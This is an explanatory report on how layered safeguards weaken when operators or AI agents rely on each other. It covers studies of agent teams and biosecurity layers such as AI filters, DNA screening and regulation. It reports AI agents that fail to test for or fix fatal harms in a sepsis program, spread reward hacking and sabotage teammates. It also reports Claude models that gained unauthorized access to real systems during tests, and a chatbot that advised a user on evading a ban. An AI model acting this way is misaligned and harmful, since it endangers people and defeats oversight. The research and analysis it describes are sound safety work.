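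Average results can therefore also be misleading. A hospital ward can estimate how many errors its nurses will miss next year from how many they missed this year, if the work stays much the same, but a nuclear site that has stopped every mock attack of one kind still knows little about how well it would stop other kinds. This is a reason to let mock attackers choose their own approach, as security organizations often do. Adding a layer of security can also lead attackers to switch to another approach or site, so the benefit may be smaller than a test against a fixed attack suggests.

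On the other hand, opponents, unlike errors, can be deterred. Suppose someone will attempt a break-in only if they think the chance of success is at least 10%. If they know of only one layer, which misses 20% of attempts, they will try. If they suspect there is a second, equally good and independent layer, they will put their chances at 4% and stay away. Because deterrence depends on what they believe, a hidden second layer could prevent an attack that it would have failed to stop, whether because its guards shirk or because it has the same blind spot as the first.

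This kind of deterrence has limits. An insider may know what the hidden layers are and how well they work. Poor odds also give people less reason to hold back if they can fail without being caught and try again. And a site can't easily tell whether deterrence is working, because years without an attack could mean either that its guards scared people off or that nobody was interested.

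## Teams of AI agents

AI agents fall somewhere between human guards and the backup parts of a machine. An agent is a program in which a language model works on a task largely by itself, writing files, running code and sending messages. Agents don't get tired or bored, but they might still loaf if their instructions tell them that other agents are working on the same project.

Whether agents rely on each other matters because AI systems now do much of the checking in some safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written in the affected chats for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff read 92 transcripts. If the model missed something dangerous, probably no person saw it.

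### Nine agents and a sepsis program

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent doing a whole job with a team of nine agents, all copies of the same model. A manager agent divided the team's job into eight parts and gave each to a coder agent. The coders worked in a shared folder but couldn't message each other.

The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had the records of 400 patients, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 others, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because catching 27 of the 28 cases cost at least $1,445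 per patient on average, and the budget covered treatment for only 14 people.

In a second task, agents wrote a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, half of which were misinformation. The safety goal was to keep misinformation to 5% of the list, and the business goal was to reach five million views. These goals also conflicted, because the false articles attracted more readers.

The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored than single agents. In the first task, the safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught; in the second, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Each figure is based on roughly 30 team runs and 30 single-agent runs.

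| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. In a third task, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for harmless projects and some for harmful ones, such as getting around sanctions. Another model scored the proposals against the principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored clearly lower than a single Opus 4.1 agent, and Opus 4.7 teams scored somewhat lower than a single Opus 4.7 agent. The other models had smaller gaps. A developer therefore can't tell from one task how a team will behave on another, or assume that a more capable model will make a safer team.

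A lower safety score could reflect a deliberate choice to put cost first rather than a failure, but that seems unlikely for Mythos Preview on the sepsis task. One remedy raised its teams' average score by 84 points, so they can't have caught more than about 16% of cases without it. Treating 14 patients at random would have caught about 14% of cases within budget. A team that had carefully weighed deaths against costs should have done better.

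The experiment followed up on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, in which Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had found similar gaps with differently organized teams. Human raters in that study also judged the teams' consulting proposals less ethical, so the gap didn't result only from using an AI judge. The gap nearly disappeared on the sepsis and consulting tasks with Opus 4.5, which makes the large sepsis gaps with the later Opus 4.6 and 4.7 more surprising. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, but one scored poorly even alone and the other struggled with basic steps such as formatting emails. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so it is unclear how far their results apply to other companies' models.

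### How the harm got past the team

To find out what had gone wrong, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had run the complete program on real patient records and whether any had seen it miss sepsis cases. If an agent had seen this, the model recorded whether it tried to fix the problem, deflected it by naming someone else who should fix it, argued that it needed no fixing, or ignored it. The model had to support each finding with a quotation.

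Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to discover harm, and to try to fix the harm they found. Teams tested less often even though a team counted as having tested if just one of its nine agents did. In the staged seizure experiment, extra witnesses barely changed the calculated chance that somebody would act, whereas in these AI teams that chance fell.

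The researchers then pooled 1,054 sepsis runs from all five models and used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a gap remains between runs in which the agents behaved alike.

| Behaviours held equal | Single agent's lead over the team |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and discovering harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

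The three behaviours together account for 84% of the gap. On the news recommender, they account for only 16% (the lead shrinks from 12.4 points to 10.4), and that share was not statistically significant.

Most of the reduction in the sepsis gap comes in the last row, but a team that never tested its program also counts as never having tried to fix it, because it hadn't discovered the harm. Teams discovered harm in only about 27% of sepsis runs, which suggests that they more often failed to look for harm than saw it and let it pass.

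The 84% also does not prove cause and effect. The researchers randomly assigned runs to a single agent or a team, so that difference caused the gap, but they did not randomly assign testing or fixing. Agents that happened to be unusually cautious in a run might have both run more tests and treated more patients. The labelling model also had access to each run's outcome, which could have made it more likely to find neglect in runs that ended badly.

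A transcript is better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), what agents wrote about responsibility had little connection to their behavior. So a record that nobody ran the program is more trustworthy than an agent's explanation for not acting on a problem.

### Loafing or staying within an assigned task

None of this shows that the coders loafed, because each had a different part of the job and nobody was assigned to check the whole program. In this respect, the teams are more like the AWACS crew, where nobody was tracking the helicopters, than like the Berlin pairs.

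Agents that stay within an assigned task are often following their instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train agents to follow specifications closely, and that an agent that goes beyond its assignment can also do damage. They still call the result diffusion of responsibility, because agents that would have prevented a harm when working alone failed to do so in a team. The term is fair, but this problem is different from reduced effort, and telling agents to try harder may not solve it.

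The comparison also changed several things at once. Unlike a single agent, a coder had colleagues, a narrower assignment and a manager. A test closer to the Berlin experiments would give two agents the same complete check and vary only whether each knew about the other.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) offers some evidence that agents hold back in larger groups. In one of its simulations, each agent ran jobs for a different researcher, and all the agents shared a computing budget that was too small. As groups grew from four agents to 16, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The average number of agents that acted therefore fell from 2.6 to 1.6 with the first model but rose from 3.3 to 4 with the second. Because the agents served different people and the scenarios varied with group size,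 the simulation doesn't cleanly measure social loafing.

### Agents that agree too easily

Despite its title, *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) comes closer to testing a primed check. Shehata and Li gave models problems along with a wrong answer that other AI systems supposedly supported. When two systems supposedly backed the wrong answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on one problem set and from 98% to 9% on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave way. The models that gave way often worked out the right answer in their reasoning and then gave the wrong one, much like the inexperienced nurses who deferred to a senior colleague. Hiding the first checker's answer may therefore be as useful for AI systems as for people.

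Separating the checkers won't help much if they are copies that make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how 30 agents started work on a game at the same time and 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. The company warns that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how closely members of a group resemble each other. The correlation between two members was 0.56 to 0.85 for AI agents that debated a question and 0.02 to 0.35 in studies of human groups. By a standard formula, *n* members with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Nine debating agents would then be equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent agents, and nine people to 2.4 to 7.8 independent people. The paper describes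 a structural similarity between AI and human groups and doesn't claim that the agents loaf.

Copies can still complement each other if they work differently. In another experiment by Anthropic, agents that coordinated through a forum found 266 software vulnerabilities. Agents that each searched an assigned section of code, using about a quarter as much computation, found only 21, but the forum group had missed nine of those.

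### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to make the teams as safe as single agents. Having agents review each other's work, the remedy most like a double-check, did not reliably help. It made little difference whether the reviewer was a partner, another coder or the manager, or whether reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. In transcripts from Shen and colleagues, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work, which suggests one reason. One agent approved a plan that maximized misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Rejecting bad work may not stop it from spreading either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, even though a reviewer had rejected all but one of the cheats.

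Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't reliably help either. It worked better when the manager appointed a safety lead, one coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager shared with all the coders. The table shows how many points each remedy added to the teams' safety score on the sepsis task. The last column shows how many points a team needed to match a single agent.

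| Model | Group chat | Specification | Safety lead | Specification and lead | Needed to match a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54 | 54 | 79 | 84 | 59 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 29 | 36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −3 | 7 | 38 | 36 | 35 |
| Opus 4.1 | 6 | 11 | −1 | 11 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 19 | 1 |

The lead's success fits the volunteer's dilemma, because naming one agent settles who should act. Authority alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because when all the coders were responsible, they too were told to fix safety problems anywhere in the program. The specification seems to have worked differently. It didn't lead to more testing, and the researchers infer that it made each coder more cautious.

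Adding a safety lead does not always solve the problem. On the news recommender, a lead alone added an average of only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance, while the combination recovered 8.5 of the 12.4 points that separated teams from single agents. On the consulting task with Opus 4.1, an ethics lead from outside the usual chain of command was enough to raise the team's score above the single agent's. But when Anthropic made one agent the "CEO" of a group building a game, it made little difference. That agent assigned work generally and was not given a specific neglected job.

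A remedy has to address the cause of the failure. In the shared-budget simulation by Paliskara and colleagues, adding a lead improved results at every group size. In another of their simulations, agents often placed group orders before reading a message about what one person wanted. When the researchers reran failed orders by Claude Opus 5 with no changes, 46% came out right. Letting only a lead place the order gave about the same result, 47%. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the share to 73%.

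Instructions to every agent can also work if they are specific. In a simulated clinic, each agent had to get an urgent patient an appointment, but many offered a later date or a place on a waiting list instead. Telling all the agents to book a same-day visit before ending the call, and to act on information from other callers, raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. Each agent already had its own patient, so the agents didn't have to work out who was responsible for each one.

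Asking every agent to watch the others can reduce a team's output. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), four agents cooked soup together in a video game, with one of them secretly following instructions to disrupt the work. When that agent kept putting ingredients in inconvenient places, its teammates identified it as the source of trouble in 97% of games, but showed no clear recovery afterwards. Telling agents to work out who was causing problems helped somewhat in this case, but it cut the output of teams with no saboteur by 37.5%. Leaving the checking to a safety lead might avoid some of this loss, because the other agents could keep working.

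## Who runs the safeguards against AI misuse

Nobody is in charge of all the safeguards against AI misuse, whereas in the AI teams a manager could make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program. AI developers, DNA suppliers, laboratories, police forces and others each run some of the layers. Each operator decides how strict to make its own layers and how much to spend on them, within any legal limits.

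The table lists the layers of safeguards that someone could encounter if they asked an AI model for help with a biological weapon and then tried to build it.

| Layer | Operator | Can see | Cannot see | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | AI developer | The conversation | Who is really asking, and why | The developer's leaders |
| Automated filters | AI developer | Requests and answers | What the user does with an answer | The developer's leaders |
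| Account monitoring and bans | AI developer | Patterns across an account's conversations | The same person's use of other companies' models | The developer's leaders |
| Checks on customers of an app or cloud service | Application or cloud company | Who the customer is and how they pay | Often, which answers would be dangerous | Its own leaders, and the developer under their contract |
| Customer and sequence screening | DNA supplier, or a screening company it hires | The customer and the ordered DNA | Conversations with an AI model, and orders placed elsewhere | Its own leaders, and the US government for some orders |
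| Laboratory checks | University or company | Staff, purchases and experiments | What staff do at home | Funders and regulators |
| Investigation | Police and security agencies | Other operators' reports, and whatever their legal powers reach | Attempts that nobody has noticed or reported | Governments and courts |

Few people would encounter every safeguard. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer avoids the developer's filters and account monitoring, and someone who works alone avoids most laboratory checks. DNA screening works the same way whichever model a person used, or if they used none. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) note in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that researchers regard DNA synthesis as the key chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical material. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University cautioned that people can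 alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch, as reported by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

### Safeguards inside an AI company

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests must still identify them from little more than the conversation. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company will keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose. It will also control which trusted users are exempt from them, stage mock attacks, and pay outsiders who find weaknesses.

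Refusals and classifiers are both less reliable when harmful work resembles ordinary research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked all questions about toxins would obstruct this kind of medical research, while a more permissive one might let through requests from a skilled user who hides a harmful purpose.

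Staff who monitor accounts can compare many conversations and ban a user whose requests are dangerous when taken together. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes malicious activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. In one case, according to the US news outlet WDBO, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. The company could describe only the attempts it had noticed, so these cases don't show what share it missed. A banned user can also go to another developer, which may not know about the ban.

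The people who run these safeguards mostly answer to their own company's leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the *Preparedness Framework* and recommends which safeguards to require.

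### Companies between the developer and the user

Many people use a model through an application or cloud service run by a company other than the model's developer. That company usually knows its customers better than the developer does, while the developer knows more about what the model can do. The developer may see requests from thousands of people under one business account. The contract between the two companies largely determines what each must check.

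Anthropic's use of outside vendors shows how a layer of this kind can fail. The Next Web reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from the special platforms where people rate and correct its models' answers. Outside vendors vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had access. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 appears to be its label for people trying to make weapons of a known kind, the less demanding of the two biological threats it plans for.

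The disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic left the classifiers off because it trusted the vendors. The vendors also supplied workers rather than selling access to a product, so the case is only a partial guide to how well cloud platforms check their customers.

### DNA suppliers

A biologist can usually order a piece of DNA by sending its sequence to a supplier, which makes and ships it. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent rules and guidance for suppliers and finds that they largely agree. Suppliers should verify the identity of every customer. If an order contains a sequence of concern, meaning DNA that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent, the supplier should also verify that the customer and the intended use are legitimate.

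A DNA supplier can't tell from an order whether an AI model helped design it, and doesn't see what the customer has bought from its competitors. If one supplier turns a customer away, the customer can try another. To make this harder, several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol for screening orders and customers. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 most major suppliers screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. The IGSC's members include large Chinese suppliers such as BGI, even though China has no national screening policy.

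Membership of the IGSC is voluntary. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* explains that countries also don't have to adopt ISO 20688-2, the 2024 international standard for screening orders.

Benchtop synthesizers are machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A laboratory that owns one no longer has to send each sequence to a supplier, so the machine itself needs some way to block dangerous sequences.

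### What the law requires in December 2026

| Safeguard | Legal position |
|---|---|
| AI developers' biological safeguards | Mostly voluntary, with some general duties in California and the EU |
| DNA screening for US laboratories with federal life-science funding | A condition of funding, in full force from October 2027 |
| DNA screening for other US customers | Mostly voluntary, with two bills before Congress |
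| DNA screening in the UK | Voluntary, under government guidance |
| DNA screening in the EU | Varies by country, with an EU-wide duty proposed |
| The IGSC protocol | Voluntary |

The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, describes the safeguards on the most advanced AI models as "mostly voluntary". Anthropic calls its own policy a voluntary framework and addresses legal requirements, such as those in California's SB 53, in separate documents. The EU's AI Act also imposes duties on developers. But these laws largely let companies decide which filters to use and which requests their models should refuse.

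The US government tightened its rules for synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a national screening policy known as NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, sets out the main duties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Laboratories that receive federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. To gain approval, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

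Several organizations share the work of nucleic acid synthesis screening. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and verify the screening programs, and the Department of Health and Human Services will keep a public list of approved suppliers. A supplier can meet some requirements jointly with other companies. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

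NSTM-6 is much stronger than the 2024 framework it replaced, under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. But it is a condition of funding, so it doesn't bind private laboratories or the suppliers that serve only them. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy also doesn't cover synthesizers that laboratories already own, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. A future administration could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

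Existing US export controls and rules for especially dangerous pathogens and toxins restrict certain transfers, regardless of who funds the research. A 2022 California law deals with gene synthesis at the state's public universities. None of these laws imposes a general duty to screen gene synthesis orders. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could create one, but neither has become law.

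US rules can affect suppliers abroad too, because US customers buy roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a US requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. Their estimate predates NSTM-6 and assumes a rule for the whole US market, so a rule for federally funded buyers alone would probably affect fewer orders.

The UK government published its nucleic acid screening guidance in October 2024. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the government asks suppliers to verify the customer's identity for every order and to have customers update their details every 18 months. Customers should declare any sequences of concern in advance. The guidance has no penalties comparable to losing US federal funding.

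The European Commission proposed a compulsory screening system in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. In the text on the Council of the EU's website, the Commission describes existing national rules on screening as "divergent or absent". The act would create screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesizers, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Health ministers held only a first debate on the regulation in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

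### Tests of DNA screening

The usefulness of a duty to screen depends on how well the screening works. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested whether four screening programs could recognize short pieces of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Developers had recently patched all four to handle such designs better. Two robustly detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, which exceeded the US framework's standard at the time. Upgraded versions of the other two performed better than before.

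This is encouraging because 50 nucleotides is also the threshold in NSTM-6, and the patches and upgrades suggest that developers can fix weaknesses once somebody finds them. But Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, also warned that the field urgently needs other methods as AI design tools improve. The test also covered software rather than suppliers. An employee can still approve an order that a program correctly flags, or the supplier may not use the program at all. NIST plans to run mock attacks against suppliers as well as programs, which would come closer to measuring the miss rate of the whole layer.

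For now, the figures for whole suppliers are goals. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization. More than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers should recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to companies that screen, meeting both targets exactly would leave 28% of companies likely to miss a dangerous order.

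That share would matter most if an attacker knew which companies were in it. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily find a weak supplier. As with a hidden layer of guards at a nuclear site, the uncertainty could deter people even if some screening is poor. The public list of approved US suppliers might reduce that uncertainty somewhat, but laboratories need the list to follow the rules.

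### Laboratories and police

A laboratory can see things that no supplier can, such as whether a researcher's order fits their assigned project. Under the UK guidance, both customers and suppliers have checks to make. NSTM-6 gives US institutions a strong financial reason to control what their researchers buy. But Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that the policy will greatly increase the workload of biosafety officers, the staff who would do much of this checking.

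Police and security agencies depend heavily on reports from the other operators, and they will receive more under NSTM-6. NTI notes that approved screening programs will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. The FBI may therefore hear about the same order twice. NIST is to write standard timelines for both kinds of report.

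AI companies can have more discretion over reporting. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had shared intelligence about misuse with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". An agency could connect a suspicious conversation with a suspicious DNA order only if both the AI developer and the DNA supplier report to it. Neither company can easily make that connection alone.

### What AI developers count on

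Developers' published frameworks focus more on their own and their competitors' safeguards than on those run by DNA suppliers or the police. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to assessing the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". The policy names no safeguard run by a DNA supplier or the police, but it requires the company's regular Risk Reports to cover any other considerations material to the risk, which could include DNA screening. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly uses threat models that "take our safeguards into account".

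Both companies do want stronger defences elsewhere. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to new biological weapons early. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that societies need to use AI to strengthen their resilience faster than AI increases the risk.

The clearest statement about a safeguard run by another organization is an open letter of June 2026 asking US legislators to make DNA screening mandatory. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of companies that manufacture synthetic DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which helped organize the letter. In the full text, in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis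 Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories warn that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. They also want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace an order that screening missed.

The letter shows that the heads of AI companies consider DNA screening important and think that voluntary screening isn't enough, but it doesn't show that they rely on screening when they set their own safeguards. They could reasonably support it instead because they don't trust any single safeguard, including their own. According to the letter, support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

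### Safeguards that depend on competitors

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

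These conditions would prevent a quiet or unlimited retreat, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them. The clause may have changed. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

Regardless of what other companies do, Anthropic plans to keep its protections against known biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, and to apply protections at least as strong against its AI being used to develop new ones. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, also interprets these commitments as unilateral in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

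Some of Anthropic's other commitments depend on competitors. For example, if all competitors with similarly powerful models can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risks, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection, and delay its own models if necessary. Before February 2026, it promised more broadly in its policy to reduce the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever others did. It now makes recommendations for the whole industry instead, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

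Anthropic attributes this change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards and the others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the volunteer's dilemma, a party can hold back because one other volunteer is enough to protect everyone. Anthropic's concern is nearly the reverse, because one careful developer may protect hardly anyone if users can switch to a careless one, but either situation can give a company a reason to do less. Anthropic's argument is about pausing development. It is a poor reason to weaken a biological filter that the company can afford to run anyway, which may be why Anthropic didn't extend it to those filters.

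Anthropic also assesses marginal risk, which is the danger its models add given the danger that other companies' models already pose. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes with approval that the company's August 2026 report covers both marginal and absolute risk. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it. This is a useful restraint because two developers could each point to the other's models and conclude that their own add little danger.

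All these commitments are easier to change than a law. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes quickly, but another operator that relied on a particular safeguard would have to keep checking that it was still in place.

### Whether DNA suppliers count on AI companies

NSTM-6 requires approved suppliers to screen every order above the length threshold, even if an AI developer has already vetted the customer. Suppliers outside the policy can decide whether to rely on the developer's vetting instead.

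Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a proof of concept described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, would link the two layers more closely. It adds a hidden watermark to proteins that an AI tool designs, without stopping them from working. A DNA supplier could look for the watermark to learn where a design came from, which it can't normally tell from the sequence. The absence of a watermark wouldn't show that an order was safe, because the sequence could have come from nature or from a tool that doesn't add one. Suppliers would still have to check what the DNA does.

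## How AI safeguard operators could come to rely on each other

None of the studies of nurses, pilots, students and AI agents examined an organization that runs a safeguard against AI misuse. Dung and Mai came closest, but they compared safety techniques rather than operators. It is therefore an inference that an AI developer might do less because a DNA supplier also checks, or vice versa. There are plausible mechanisms for this effect, and a few real incidents are relevant to it, but we can't tell from them how strong it is.

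### What reliance would cost

Suppose everyone who tries to build a biological weapon first asks an AI model for help and then orders DNA. The developer's safeguards stop 90% of attempts, and the supplier stops 80% of those that reach it. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Developer stops | Supplier stops, of those that reach it | Attempts that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 2% |
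| 90% | 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | Supplier doesn't screen | 10% |

If the two layers are independent, 2% of attempts pass both. If the supplier relies on the developer and stops only half of what reaches it, 5% pass. If the developer also relies on the supplier and stops only 80% of attempts, 10% pass, the same as if the developer were careful and the supplier didn't screen DNA orders. That is five times as many as with independent layers, yet each company still stops at least half of the attempts it sees and could honestly report that its safeguards work.

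The supplier's rate could also fall to 50% even if the supplier didn't rely on the developer. People who get past a developer's filters are probably more skilled or patient than average, so they may be harder for a supplier to catch too. The joint result would be the same, but the remedy would be better screening tools rather than a stronger sense of responsibility.

### Treating an earlier approval as evidence

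One operator's approval is evidence that a customer is harmless. If one customer in 1,000 means harm and the developer stops 90% of those, only about one in 10,000 of the remaining customers means harm. A supplier that knew this would have good reason to be less suspicious. But the estimate that 2% of harmful attempts pass both checks already includes the developer's success, and it assumes that the supplier catches 80% of the dangerous customers who remain. A supplier that checks less carefully because of the approval, and still expects only 2% to pass, is counting the approval twice.

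Supplier staff would show automation bias if they shipped a strange order because no AI developer or screening program had raised an alarm. Whole organizations can make such errors too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, despite substantial evidence against the system's figures. This is only a loose parallel, because the Post Office trusted a false accusation rather than a false all-clear. The paper's comparison of two US missile-defence systems is more useful here. The Army's procedures for Patriot favoured trusting the automation, while the Navy's procedures for AEGIS favoured human judgement. A DNA supplier's procedures could similarly encourage staff to rely on others' checks, by letting them skip a step for customers whom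 somebody else has vetted.

At present, DNA suppliers seldom learn whether an AI developer has approved a customer. The US government's planned list of approved DNA suppliers seems more likely to lead people to rely on each other's checks. A university safety officer who sees that an order went to an approved supplier might be less likely to ask whether the DNA fits the researcher's project.

### Spending less because others exist

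A company can also rely on others when it sets its budget, even if its staff check every case as carefully as before. Suppose the developer is deciding whether to pay for safeguards that would stop 90% of attempts instead of 80%. Of the ten more attempts they would stop in every hundred, a supplier that catches 80% would have stopped eight anyway, so the improvement prevents only two. A better supplier makes the expense even harder to justify. The developer also bears the whole cost, including customers lost to false alarms, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

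If the supplier's catch rate falls to 50%, the same improvement prevents five attempts in a hundred, and a well-informed developer might decide it is now worth the money. A developer that doesn't know about the drop will keep spending as if the improvement would prevent only two. This kind of reliance therefore does the most damage when operators know that other safeguards exist but not how well they work.

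Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published safety policy describes weakening a filter because DNA suppliers screen their orders. The nearest documented incidents involved AI models acting on their own, rather than people misusing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models, while being tested for hacking ability, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic adds to released versions. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

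Testers leave these safeguards off to find out what a model can do, not to save money or effort, but doing so is safe only if the isolation works. The incident shows how the safety of omitting one safeguard can depend on another that nobody has adequately verified. The same could happen if a developer relaxed a filter because of screening elsewhere.

### Tasks that belong to no one

An AI developer can ban a dangerous user, a DNA supplier can refuse an order, and police can investigate a report. Each may do its job properly while nobody passes the information on, much as nobody on the AWACS was tracking the helicopters. A ban can also make a problem look solved when the developer just can't see what the user is doing anymore.

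One test of this explanation is the February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia, Canada, whose attacker had used OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), the chatbot gave the attacker advice on avoiding another account ban, which implies that OpenAI had already imposed one. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for failing to warn police after flagging conversations linked to the shooting, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

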